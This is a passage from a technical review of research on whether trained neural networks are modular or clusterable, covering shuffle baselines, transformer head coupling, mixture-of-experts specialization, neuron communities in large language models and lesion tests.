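The networks trained with an L1 penalty and pruning are the clearest example. Their n-cut of 10.06 is poor, but the 2.72 of their shuffled copies is more striking. A plausible explanation is that the L1 penalty leaves a few heavy weights among many that are almost zero. In a working network, a heavy weight leading into a neuron is of little use unless another leads out of it, so the heavy weights form paths from the input to the output. Shuffling breaks up these paths, and many heavy weights then connect two neurons that have no other strong connection. Such isolated pairs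 make excellent clusters as measured by n-cut. If this explanation is right, the L1 networks compared badly because shuffling made their copies so easy to cluster, and the test didn't show that the networks themselves are unusually tangled.

Shuffling also spreads the weight more evenly across neurons and input pixels. In a trained network, some neurons have much more total weight than others, and pixels at the edge of an MNIST image carry almost no information. Some of the difference in n-cut may therefore reflect differences in total weight between neurons rather than groups of neurons. A null model that kept each neuron's total weight, as the one used to compute Q does, could separate these two possibilities.

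Filan and colleagues also tried a stricter shuffle, which leaves the zeros in place and permutes only the remaining weights. Each neuron stays connected to the same neurons, and only the strengths of the connections change. If a trained network still divides more cleanly than these shuffled copies, the arrangement of its connection strengths must contribute to the division.

The two shuffles can give opposite results. Suppose we prune the eight-neuron example by setting all its weights of 0.1 to zero, which leaves two disconnected halves. An ordinary shuffle would usually connect the halves, so the network would pass the test easily. The stricter shuffle preserves the pattern of zeros, which contains all of the network's structure. It would only exchange weights of 0.9 with one another, so every copy would be identical to the original and the network would fail.

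For the real networks, shuffled copies that kept the zero pattern generally had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled ones, especially after training with dropout, so the pattern of pruned weights made the networks easier to divide. The trained networks tended to have even lower n-cuts, so their structure also depended on the strengths of the remaining weights.

The test also cannot detect any difference if the algorithm divides the network into early and late layers. Shuffling within a layer doesn't change the total weight between layers, so this division has exactly the same n-cut in the trained network and in every shuffled copy. This may be why the effect disappeared when the researchers asked for only two clusters.

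Depth probably also affects the scores of the ImageNet models. A 48-layer network with equal total weight between neighboring layers and no modular structure has an n-cut of about 2.8, instead of 11, when it is divided into twelve blocks of four successive layers. Low scores for deep and shallow networks are therefore not comparable. The 1.4 percent difference for ResNet-50 may understate how much training rearranged the weights within each layer, because trained and shuffled networks share whatever part of the score comes from depth.

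### Why training makes networks clusterable

Clusterability might be a side effect of the training algorithm that would appear with any data, or it might depend on the network learning something. To distinguish these possibilities, Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels.

With 60,000 such images and the usual amount of training, the networks learned nothing, and running the training algorithm was not enough to make them clusterable. Before pruning, they were no more clusterable than untrained networks. After pruning, none of the 10 networks trained without dropout was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies.

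The researchers then made the task learnable by cutting the dataset to 3,000 images and training for 100 epochs without pruning and 100 with it. Without dropout, the networks memorized the labels, and all 10 were significantly clusterable. Their average n-cut matched that of the Fashion-MNIST networks. With dropout, most networks failed to memorize the labels, and only three were significantly clusterable.

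These results tie clusterability to learning, but not necessarily to a division of the task into meaningful subtasks. Random images with random labels have no edges, shapes or categories that different parts of a network could handle. If memorizing noise produces as much clusterability as recognizing clothes, then a significant test result is not evidence of such a division. It may only show that learning concentrates weight along some routes through the network.

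The link with learning isn't perfect either. In a third experiment, the researchers trained networks on the 60,000 random images for 1,000 epochs. The networks still did no better than chance. After pruning, however, 1 of 10 without dropout and 3 of 10 with dropout beat all their shuffled copies, a result Filan and colleagues called somewhat ambiguous. The three with dropout are unlikely to be due to luck, because each network had only about a 0.3 percent chance of passing by accident. Dropout may therefore have a small effect even when a network learns nothing.

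The researchers used mixed datasets to test more directly whether clusters correspond to different kinds of input. They combined pairs of datasets from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set they called LINES, in which the network had to count white vertical lines. In one version, the first five labels belonged to one dataset and the last five to the other. In another, every label covered images from both, so the same output might mean three lines or the digit 3. If regions of a network specialize by type of input, a network trained on a mixture should divide more cleanly than one trained on either dataset alone.

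The prediction did not hold consistently. Some mixtures gave lower n-cuts than both of their parts, and others gave values in between. This counts against a simple correspondence between clusters and input types. It doesn't rule out specialization, because neurons that handle digits and neurons that count lines could be in the same cluster, and the n-cut cannot detect a division within a cluster.

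### From "surprisingly modular" to "clusterable"

The group's claims became more modest as the evidence grew. The 2020 paper first appeared as *Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, and a revision added "Pruned" to the front of the title. This narrowed the claim, since the paper's main comparisons with shuffled copies used networks with 90 percent of their weights removed. The paper also used "modular" and "clusterable" more or less interchangeably, although Filan and colleagues conceded that their networks remained rather monolithic. They also warned that their work gave almost no understanding of what the supposed modules did, and that people might mistake a little transparency for a lot.

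The 2021 paper, which superseded it, dropped both "surprisingly" and "modular" from the title. It claims that trained networks are typically more clusterable than randomly initialized ones, and often more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights. The first difference could arise simply because training makes weights more unequal, so only the second comparison tests how the weights are arranged. That second result held for fully connected networks with dropout and pruning but for few small convolutional ones, so "often" seems fair.

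In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) kept this wording, treated clusterability as a first step, and argued that modularity helps people understand a network only if it has some functional relevance.

### Transformers

Few researchers have extended this work to transformers. The closest studies, from 2025 and 2026, use different graphs, scores or null models, so none replicates the shuffle test on a large language model.

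The study by Golechha and colleagues is the closest to a direct successor. They applied spectral clustering to pre-trained models and found highly enmeshed clusters, with a lot of weight running between them. This agrees with the high absolute n-cuts of the image classifiers. Their study, which included the language models GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, was mainly about training networks to have cleaner divisions.

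Other work touches on the question in passing. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) used random permutations of the weight matrix as a null model, but it studied small networks and measured the tendency of a neuron's neighbors to connect to one another rather than modularity. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which presents a language model related to the transformer, reported that a graph with positive modularity appeared in its parameter matrices during training. A positive value alone is weak evidence of modular structure, since even random graphs have positive modularity. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) calculated modularity for graphs of attention heads in the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) built graphs from neurons' activity but noted that it had not yet identified modularity in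 them.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) is the most thorough analysis of transformer weights. A transformer needs a different kind of graph because most of its components are not directly connected. Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and add their results to the residual stream, a shared list of numbers that later components read from. One head can communicate with a later one if the directions it writes to overlap with the directions the later head reads from.

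Wang measures this overlap with a coupling coefficient, C = ‖RW‖/(‖R‖‖W‖), where W is the matrix the first component writes with, R is the matrix the second reads with, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two single neurons, C is the absolute cosine of the angle between the first's output weights and the second's input weights. C ranges from 0, when the second component can receive nothing from the first, to 1.

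The null model randomly rotates one component's directions relative to the other's, keeping the strengths with which each component reads and writes. The average of C² is then exactly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. In the smallest GPT-2, d is 768, so C is typically about 0.04 by chance. Rotation suits the residual stream better than shuffling individual weights because components communicate through directions in the stream, not through its separate coordinates.

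In an untrained GPT-2, coupling was more than two standard deviations above chance in about 2 percent of head pairs and more than two below in about another 2 percent. In seven trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, 70 to 89 percent of head pairs differed from chance by more than two standard deviations. Many were less coupled than chance, as if training had kept their signals apart. In copies of two Pythia models saved at different stages of training, strong coupling appeared first, within 1,000 steps, and most of the below-chance coupling developed later.

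The weights of trained transformers are therefore far from random, but this finding concerns pairs of neurons, which can be strongly coupled without forming separable groups. The smallest GPT-2 has 140,927 pairs with a C of at least 0.2, compared with 14 expected by chance. This difference is highly significant, but these pairs make up only about 0.02 percent of all the neuron pairs that could communicate.

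Wang looked for groups by drawing a graph of GPT-2's 144 heads. Nearly half the pairs exceeded the rotation baseline, so Wang linked only pairs with exceptionally strong coupling compared with others the same number of layers apart. The main connected part had 133 heads and 717 links. A standard search for high Q divided it into five communities, giving a Q of 0.283. Each community was spread over at least eight of the model's twelve layers.

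Wang reports a Q of 0.283 for this graph but gives no Q for randomized versions of it. A formula that Guimerà and colleagues derived for random graphs predicts a best Q of about 0.27 for a random graph with as many nodes and links. This estimate is rough because it ignores differences in link strength and the fact that some heads have many more links than others. Still, a Q of 0.283 by itself is no evidence that GPT-2's heads form separate groups.

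The partition seems to reflect something about what the heads do, even though its Q is no higher than chance could produce. Ten runs of the search from different random starts gave fairly similar communities, whereas random graphs tend to have many different divisions that score about equally well. In every run, one community also contained all five heads that Wang had identified from their behavior as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and help the model copy what came after it. If five heads were placed at random among communities of these sizes, they would all land in the same one only about 0.2 percent of the time.

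## Grouping neurons by their activity and effects

Researchers can also group neurons by their activity on different inputs, or by how much that activity affects the output, without using the weight graph. These measures depend on the data, the biases and the signs of the weights, which the weight graph omits. Some also avoid the rescaling problem, because rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change how its activity correlates with that of other neurons.

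### Correlations with inputs, outputs and other neurons

Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, described each hidden neuron by a list of correlations, one for every input and every output of the network. If x is the value of an input and o is the neuron's activity, the entry for that input is

v = mean[(x − x̄)(o − ō)] / √(mean[(x − x̄)²] × mean[(o − ō)²]),

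where the means run over the dataset and a bar marks an average. The entries for the outputs use the same formula. In a network that classified digits from images of 14 × 14 pixels, each neuron therefore had a list of 206 numbers. Watanabe treated two neurons as having the same role if their lists were identical or differed only in sign, which is reasonable because a negative outgoing weight can reverse a sign. An algorithm flipped the lists to agree as far as possible before the clustering began.

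The clustering used Ward's method, which starts with every neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. Merging clusters of m and n neurons, whose average lists are a and b, adds mn/(m + n) × ‖a − b‖². The result is a tree, so the method doesn't require choosing the number of clusters in advance.

One of the four largest clusters in the digit network was most active for images with dark pixels in the shape of a 6 and light pixels in the shape of a 7. Its activity correlated positively with the output for 6 and negatively with the output for 7. Watanabe also trained a network to predict the prices of taro, radishes and carrots from their prices over the previous 36 months. One cluster correlated strongly with prices one month, one year, two years and three years earlier, while another drew almost equally on nearly all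 months.

These descriptions are easy to understand, but Ward's method would produce a tree for any set of neurons, and Watanabe did not compare the clusters with random ones. The correlations with the outputs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a neuron that responds to sixes will correlate with the output for 6 even if all its outgoing weights are zero.

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) instead correlated neurons with one another. They ranked each neuron's activities across a set of images, calculated the correlation between the ranks of two neurons (Spearman's rank correlation), and used its square as the strength of the edge between them. Rank correlation suits nonlinear networks because it is exactly 1 even when one neuron's activity is always the cube of another's, whereas ordinary correlation would be below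 1. They measured activity before the ReLU because a strongly negative sum may carry information that the ReLU would erase. They then applied spectral clustering, as for the weight graph, and tested the resulting groups by removing them.

This graph can link neurons in any two layers, whereas the weight graph links only neighboring ones. It still ignores signs, because correlations of 0.8 and −0.8 both give an edge weight of 0.64.

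### What drives a neuron and what it affects

Two neurons can be similar because the same inputs drive them or because they affect the same outputs. Lange and colleagues call these upstream and downstream similarity, and they tested whether the two lead to the same groups. For hidden neurons i and j with activities hᵢ and hⱼ, they used four measures, each averaged over the test images:

- Covariance (upstream): Sᵢⱼ = |mean[(hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ)]|.
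- Input sensitivity (upstream): Sᵢⱼ = |mean[Σₚ (∂hᵢ/∂xₚ)(∂hⱼ/∂xₚ)]|, where the sum runs over the pixels xₚ. It is high if small changes to the same pixels affect both neurons.
- Output sensitivity (downstream): Sᵢⱼ = |mean[Σ_q (∂y_q/∂hᵢ)(∂y_q/∂hⱼ)]|, where the sum runs over the outputs y_q. It is high if both neurons affect the same outputs.
- Loss interaction (downstream): Sᵢⱼ = |mean[∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ]|, where L is the loss. It is high if changing one neuron's activity alters how much the other's matters for the loss.

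Each measure also has a normalized version, Sᵢⱼ/√(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ), which lies between 0 and 1 and keeps a few highly variable neurons from dominating the result.

Upstream and downstream similarity can give opposite results, as two small networks with two independently varying inputs show. In the first network, both hidden neurons copy the first input, and each feeds its own output. Their normalized upstream similarity is 1 and their downstream similarity is 0. In the second, each hidden neuron copies a different input, and a single output adds the two. Their upstream similarity is 0 and, with a squared-error loss, their downstream similarity is 1. An analyst studying what information a group carries would put the first pair together, while one studying what a group contributes to would put the second pair together.

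Lange and colleagues trained 270 digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80 percent accuracy. In each layer, they searched for the grouping with the highest Q under each of the eight measures. They then compared the groupings using a score that is near 0 when two groupings are unrelated and high when one predicts the other. They had expected all the measures to agree, but while the upstream measures usually agreed well with one another, as did the downstream measures, the two families agreed little with each other.

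Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in 500 untrained networks, while the agreement among the upstream measures appeared only with training. Training narrowed the gap between the two families only slightly. At least in small digit classifiers, knowing which neurons respond to the same inputs is therefore a poor guide to which neurons affect the same outputs. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that digit recognition may not have a modular solution, so the two groupings might agree better on a task with separable parts.

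In the same experiments, dropout raised Q for groups based on activity more than L1 or L2 penalties did. The number of groups hardly changed, but the neurons in each group became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could supply the information when dropout switched another off. Lange and colleagues suggest that this redundancy may also explain why dropout made the weight graphs of Filan and colleagues easier to divide.

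A high Q can therefore come from neurons repeating the same signals. If a layer of 64 neurons held only four unrelated signals, each copied 16 times, its Q would be 0.75, the maximum for four equal groups. The groups would be real, but they would show only that the layer has four distinct signals, not whether those signals serve separate tasks.

### Experts in transformers

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) looked for groups of neurons in two language models, Switch Transformer and T5. Switch Transformer has mixture-of-experts layers, which replace one fully connected block with several parallel blocks, called experts. A small network, the router, selects which expert processes each word. This lets the model have many more weights without much more computation per word.

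T5 has ordinary fully connected blocks, but these can be regrouped into experts without changing the model. Leaving out the biases, a block's output is a sum with one term per neuron,

output = φ(w₁·x)u₁ + φ(w₂·x)u₂ + …,

where wᵢ holds a neuron's incoming weights and uᵢ its outgoing weights. The order of addition makes no difference, so we can put brackets around any groups of terms and call each group an expert. As long as every group still runs, the output is exactly the same. Zhang and colleagues chose the groups with an existing method, MoEfication, which looks for correlated neurons. They used 16 experts per layer in both models.

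To find out what the neurons do, they assembled 576 sub-functions, each a set of texts with yes-or-no labels. Of these, 529 required distinguishing two senses of a word, 39 required telling true facts from altered ones, and 8 came from standard language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. They took a neuron's highest activity anywhere in a text as its response to that text. Its predictivity for a sub-function is the average precision of these responses, which is high if sorting the texts by response puts those labeled "yes" at the top. They also sorted the texts in reverse and kept the better result, so predictivity runs from 0.5 (useless) to 1 (perfect).

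For each sub-function, Zhang and colleagues marked the top 1 percent of neurons in each layer. If k of a layer's N neurons are marked, an expert with n neurons should contain about kn/N marked neurons by chance. They counted an expert as functional for a category if its total number of marked neurons, summed over the category's sub-functions, was significantly higher than expected by chance (p < 0.001). They repeated the count for random groups of neurons of the same size. The table gives the percentage of groups that met this criterion.

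| Category | Switch Transformer, experts | Switch Transformer, random groups | T5, experts | T5, random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 35.4 | 22.6 | 33.8 | 25.2 |
| Facts | 26.0 | 5.2 | 21.4 | 6.1 |
| Language tasks | 21.9 | 0.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 |

Up to a quarter of the random groups passed, although only one in a thousand should have passed at the p-value used. The test assumes that sub-functions are independent, but the same neurons often rank highly for many of them, so a random group that includes a few such neurons can pass. The random groups are therefore the right baseline. Compared with them, the concentration was strong for language tasks (proportions of 0.219 against 0.003 in Switch Transformer) and modest for word senses.

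For T5, the grouping method itself produces some concentration. Two neurons with almost identical activity have almost identical predictivity for every sub-function, so any procedure that groups correlated neurons will tend to put the best predictors together. Switch Transformer doesn't have this problem, because its experts existed before training. But its router sends different words to different experts, which gives each expert its own training data. Its result shows that a division built by designers can acquire distinct functions, but is weaker evidence about whether divisions form on their own.

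Many neurons also served more than one function. The top neurons for facts and for language tasks overlapped considerably more in trained models than in untrained ones. A method that assigns each neuron to a single expert cannot show this overlap.

Zhang and colleagues then damaged T5 to test whether the experts mattered. They divided its blocks more finely, into 96 experts each, and ranked the experts by their total predictivity on four language tasks. Adding random noise to the top 10 percent of experts in the last four layers, about 3 percent of all experts in the model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30 percent, to about the level of guessing. Once the noise affected more than 6 percent of the neurons in those layers, damaging whole experts did more harm than damaging the same number of individually predictive neurons. Zhang and colleagues infer that the neurons in an expert cooperate.

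The noise also lowered accuracy on five tasks that were not used to choose the experts. The experts were clearly important, but perhaps for language understanding in general. Showing that they were specialized would have required finding an ability that the noise did not impair.

A milder experiment on Switch Transformer had a much smaller effect. After a little further training on seven tasks, average accuracy was 73.2 percent without restrictions, 74.5 percent when the last four layers could use only functional experts, and 72.8 percent when they could use only an equal number of other experts. The differences were in the expected direction, but on most individual tasks they were no larger than the variation between runs.

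To see when this organization forms, the researchers trained both models from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a copy every 5,000 steps. They ranked the experts, and separately the individual neurons, by predictivity for each sub-function, then calculated the rank correlation between successive copies. The correlation reached 0.9 after about 15 percent of training for experts and about 75 percent for neurons.

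Averages over many neurons fluctuate less than single neurons do, so some of this difference would appear with any grouping. But random groups settled more slowly than the experts, which suggests that averaging doesn't explain all of it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training fixes a coarse division of labor early and fills in the details later. This conclusion warrants caution for T5, because they took the groups from the final model and applied them to earlier copies.

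### Communities in large language models

Later researchers applied the same ideas to larger models, without starting from a fixed list of functions. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models and a collection of prompts into groups at the same time, pairing each group of neurons with a group of prompts. Their algorithm moved neurons and prompts between groups to maximize the product of the average activity within the pairs and a term that penalized very small groups. They measured a neuron's activity by how far it was above or below its usual level.

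The resulting groups matched recognizable topics, including mathematics, programming and writing. With 20 groups instead of 10, programming split into narrower groups such as code analysis and systems programming. A simple classifier given only the average activity of 15 groups in the 7-billion-parameter model identified a prompt's category 82 percent of the time.

But a classifier using groups from ordinary k-means reached 79 percent, so activity in quite different groupings also reflects a prompt's topic. A map of activity by neuron group and prompt group showed bright blocks along the diagonal, which is the pattern the algorithm searches for. The search would find faint blocks even in random numbers, just as a search for high Q finds communities in random graphs. Yu and colleagues showed that their method searches well compared with other clustering algorithms, but this comparison doesn't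 measure how much structure there was to find.

They also assigned every neuron to exactly one group. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) instead used independent component analysis, a technique from brain imaging that splits recordings into overlapping networks, so one neuron can belong to several.

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) grouped whole weight matrices, which they call "modules", rather than individual neurons. They studied three models of the Llama family. They asked ChatGPT which cognitive skills the questions in 174 multiple-choice datasets require. They also pruned a copy of each model for each dataset, and scored each matrix by multiplying the share of its weights that survived by 1 minus the change in accuracy. They combined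 these scores with the skill data to link every matrix to every skill. They then built a graph in which matrices that mattered for the same skills had strong edges between them, and used a standard algorithm to divide it into communities.

The communities of matrices had different mixtures of skills. Bhandari and colleagues also grouped the skills in a similar way, but the groups did not match the categories of cognitive science, such as memory, language and social cognition. When they trained only the community associated with a set of skills, the weights changed more than when they trained a random set of matrices of the same size, but accuracy did not clearly improve. Training all the matrices worked best.

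This seems to conflict with the clear specialization by domain that Han and colleagues found in large language models. However, the specialized neurons in that study lay side by side in the same layers, so a method whose smallest pieces are whole matrices could not have separated them. The training experiment is also weak evidence about what a community does, because part of a network may be able to learn a skill it did not previously support.

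### Features that fire together

Some researchers group directions in a layer's activity instead of neurons. They find the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and it fires when the autoencoder includes it in the sum. Features often have a more consistent meaning than neurons. For example, a feature may fire only on text about one subject.

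Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied about 16,000 features from the middle of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and recorded which features fired in each block. Their most successful measure of similarity between two features was the phi coefficient,

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(m₁ m₀ n₁ n₀).

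Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features fire, m₀₀ the number in which neither does, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only one does. In the denominator, m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of blocks with and without the first feature, and n₁ and n₀ are the same counts for the second. If the features fire independently, φ is 0.

Spectral clustering on these coefficients grouped the features into what Li and colleagues call lobes. With two lobes, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split mainly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. The clustering used no information about the features' directions, yet features in the same lobe tended to point in similar directions. The agreement between lobes and clusters of directions was 954 standard deviations above chance, and a classifier that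 predicted a feature's lobe from its direction outperformed one trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

So many standard deviations show that the agreement is not due to chance, but they don't measure how large it is, as was also true of the n-cut of ResNet-50. Li and colleagues also leave open why the lobes form.

Two features may fire together only because they respond to the same kind of document. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 blocks of text are code and the rest are prose. One feature detects closing brackets and fires in a random half of the code blocks. Another detects comments and fires in an independently chosen random half. Neither fires in prose. Each fires in 50 blocks, and they fire together in 25, ten times as often as independent features would. Across all blocks, φ = (25 × 925 − 25 × 25)/(50 × 950) ≈ 0.47, but among the code blocks alone, φ is exactly 0. The features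 are related only in that both concern code, yet a clustering algorithm would still group them.

The same problem affects groups of neurons that respond to the same topics, including those of Yu and colleagues. Calculating similarity separately within each kind of document would remove part of the problem, but each kind still contains subtopics. Researchers have to intervene on the units to find out whether those that are active together also compute something together.

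### Testing whether co-active neurons form a unit

In the most direct test, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) grouped neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by their estimated effects on the model's predictions across ten million prompts (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*). For each prompt, they estimated the influence of every neuron in the fully connected blocks with the score |h × ∂log p/∂h|, where h is the neuron's activity at the last token and p is the probability the model assigns to its most likely next token. They selected the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, linked neurons that were selected together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and split the resulting graph into communities of at most 128 neurons.

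A community had to pass three tests on new prompts, all of them at the last token and within a chosen set of layers:

- Switching off the community must change the prediction substantially.
- Switching off all the other neurons in those layers' fully connected blocks must leave the prediction nearly the same.
- Switching off the community together with those other neurons must change the prediction substantially. Otherwise the layers didn't matter for the prompt, and any group would pass the previous test.

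Shilov and colleagues found 17 neurons that were among the most influential on more than 20 percent of prompts. They left these neurons out of the communities and kept them active in the tests that switched off the rest of a layer. Some parts of a model may therefore serve almost every task. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) also restricted its analysis to features that fire rarely, after preliminary experiments in which removing frequently firing features made the output incoherent. Excluding such shared parts makes the rest look more separable than the whole model is.

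At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3 percent of the new prompts. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues changed only the score that selected the neurons. They also shuffled neurons between the successful communities without changing each community's size or layers.

| Basis for the groups | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activity × gradient | 9.9% |
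| Gradient alone | 6.3% |
| Activity alone (three versions) | 2.5–2.7% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.9% |

So groups of highly active neurons did no better than shuffled groups. Neurons that are always very active don't fully explain this result, since one of the three versions measured activity relative to each neuron's usual level. The comparison somewhat favors gradients, because the score and the tests both concern next-token prediction. It also covered only the five most active neurons per layer, and a method using correlations across all neurons might do better. Still, the result is strong evidence that being active together is not enough.

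Influencing the same predictions doesn't guarantee cooperation either. One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The last word was "an" in 99.7 percent of the prompts where the full community passed the tests. The prediction after "an" usually stayed almost the same when, of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, only these six and four always-influential ones were running.

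On a sample of 100 such prompts, removing any one of the six had almost no effect, while removing all six changed the prediction drastically. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting, in which several neurons push toward the same result and some can replace others. Switching off neurons one at a time would therefore have missed the group. The redundancy resembles the near-copies that dropout produced in digit classifiers. In a community that copies names from earlier in the text, by contrast, removing a single neuron was enough to disrupt the prediction.

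A prompt counts as explained if a community accounts for the contribution of at least one of the model's 32 layers. Only 3.3 percent of prompts had a community that accounted for the contributions of twelve or more layers. Most communities also perform small tasks. Another language model classified the communities found with one setting of the algorithm, and it labeled 42 percent as completing common phrases such as "each other" and about 4 percent as retrieving information or computing something.

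The remaining predictions may still involve such groups despite the low coverage, because the method can miss them. It places each neuron in only one community at a given setting and finds frequent behaviors more easily than rare ones. It also examines only the last token of each prompt, so it would miss a group in which some neurons process the numbers in a sum and others add them at a later position.

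## Testing groups of neurons by removing them

Researchers can test whether a network needs a group of neurons by switching the group off and measuring how much worse the network performs. They call this a lesion or an ablation. The reasoning comes from neuropsychology, where scientists infer what a brain region does from the abilities patients lose when it is damaged. For example, Han and colleagues note that damage to the language regions of the left hemisphere can severely impair language but leave formal reasoning intact.

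### Single and double dissociations

If removing group A from a network harms its arithmetic but not its grammar, the result is called a single dissociation. It suggests that A specializes in arithmetic, but arithmetic may just be more sensitive to losing neurons. For example, a network might have 100 interchangeable neurons, with arithmetic needing any 95 of them and grammar needing any 50. Removing any ten neurons would then ruin arithmetic and spare grammar, although no neuron specializes in either.

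In a double dissociation, removing another group, B, harms grammar but spares arithmetic. The network of interchangeable neurons couldn't produce this result, because any loss large enough to harm grammar would already have ruined arithmetic. A difference in difficulty between the tasks therefore can't explain a double dissociation.

Two tasks can show a double dissociation even if they share most of a network. If arithmetic uses neuron groups A and C, and grammar uses B and C, removing A impairs only arithmetic and removing B impairs only grammar, no matter how large C is. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found a similar arrangement in six models. Removing a core set of parameters that all the languages shared disrupted the models' performance in general, while removing the parameters that mattered most for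 one language caused smaller, more selective impairments.

### Removing clusters from image classifiers

Hod and colleagues used lesions to test clusters from both the weight graph and the graph of correlated activity. They divided small networks into 16 clusters and networks trained on ImageNet into 32. Neurons at different depths tend to represent different things, so the researchers split each cluster by layer and tested the pieces separately. They compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

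They measured a group's importance as the accuracy the network lost on test images when they set all weights into and out of the group to zero. They also measured coherence, meaning how consistently the group's neurons relate to the same features or classes. Their two main measures of coherence were:

- Class range: the accuracy lost on the worst-affected class minus the accuracy lost on the least-affected class. It is high if the group matters much more for some classes than for others.
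- Visualization score: the highest total activity that a single image can produce in the group. The researchers found this image by repeatedly adjusting its pixels to excite the group more.

To combine the results for a whole network, they ranked each piece among its 19 random groups. A piece that came first of the 20 received a percentile of 0.025, and one that came last received 0.975. The Fisher statistic for n pieces is

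F = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n,

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the percentiles. If the pieces are no different from random groups, all 20 ranks are equally likely and F averages 0.98. If every piece comes first, F is 3.69.

The effect measure describes the typical piece. It is the average over all pieces of 2x/(x + μ), where x is a piece's score and μ is the average score of its random groups. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.05 means that x is about 10 percent higher than μ.

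The table gives results for clusters of the whole network. All columns except the last give Fisher statistics.

| Network | Importance, weight clusters | Importance, activity clusters | Class range, weight clusters | Visualization score, weight clusters | Effect measure for importance, weight clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.46 | 0.91 | 1.32 | 1.12 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.84 |
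| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 2.12 | 1.46 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.89 | 0.49 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 1.30 | 1.13 | – | 0.93 |

VGG-16 had the highest score for importance and the lowest for class range. These results are compatible because a group can be important without mattering more for some classes than for others. If removing a group lowers accuracy by five percentage points in every class, its importance is 5 and its class range is 0. A group that detects edges might behave like this, since objects in almost every class have edges. The pieces of VGG-16's clusters were less specific to particular classes than random groups were.

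In ResNet-18, the importance score was well above chance, yet the effect measure was slightly below 1. This can happen if a few pieces matter a lot and the rest matter less than random groups. Suppose removing a random group lowers accuracy by 2 points on average. Of ten pieces, three each lower it by 3 points when removed and rank first, and the other seven each lower it by 1.5 points and rank 15th of 20. The Fisher statistic is then 1.33, because the logarithm gives the top ranks a lot of weight, but the effect measure is 0.96.

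The effect measure also tends to fall below 1 when the pieces vary widely in importance. If removing half of the pieces does no damage and removing the other half does twice as much damage as removing random groups, the average damage is the same as for random groups, but the effect measure is 0.67. ResNet-18's value of 0.926 is within two standard errors of 1, so it is weak evidence that the network's typical piece matters less than a random group.

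The visualization scores were more consistent than the class ranges. In VGG-16 and the deeper VGG-19, a single image could excite a piece of a weight-based cluster roughly 10 to 20 percent more than a random group. For clusters based on activity, this test is partly circular, because neurons with correlated activity are likely to respond to the same image. Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters were coherent with respect to input features but not classes. Their lesions therefore identified parts the networks needed, but mostly did not dissociate one class from another. The exception was VGG on CIFAR-10, with a Fisher statistic of 2.12 for class range, though its typical piece was still less class-specific than a random group.

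Clusters based on weights did about as well as clusters based on activity, which surprised the researchers because the weight graph contains no information about the data. They took this as evidence that the clusters weren't just sets of neurons carrying the same signal. Such sets would seem important because removing every copy erases the signal, while removing a random group leaves most copies in place. Clustering by activity should be better at finding copies, but it had no clear advantage. This argument doesn't rule out copies, since neurons that do the same thing often have similar weights.

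Hod and colleagues also trained networks on a task with two obvious parts. Each image showed two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. Almost every cluster in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, much more so than random groups. This illustration used correlations with pixels rather than lesions, but it suggests that the method can detect a division when the task has one.

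### Removing units chosen by function

Researchers can also start from a function and remove the units that respond most strongly to it. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) studied networks trained to recognize faces, objects or both. Networks trained on one task did poorly on the other. Networks trained on both developed separate systems for faces and objects without being instructed to. Other visual categories separated to varying degrees. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages of processing remained general and only the final stages were dedicated to faces.

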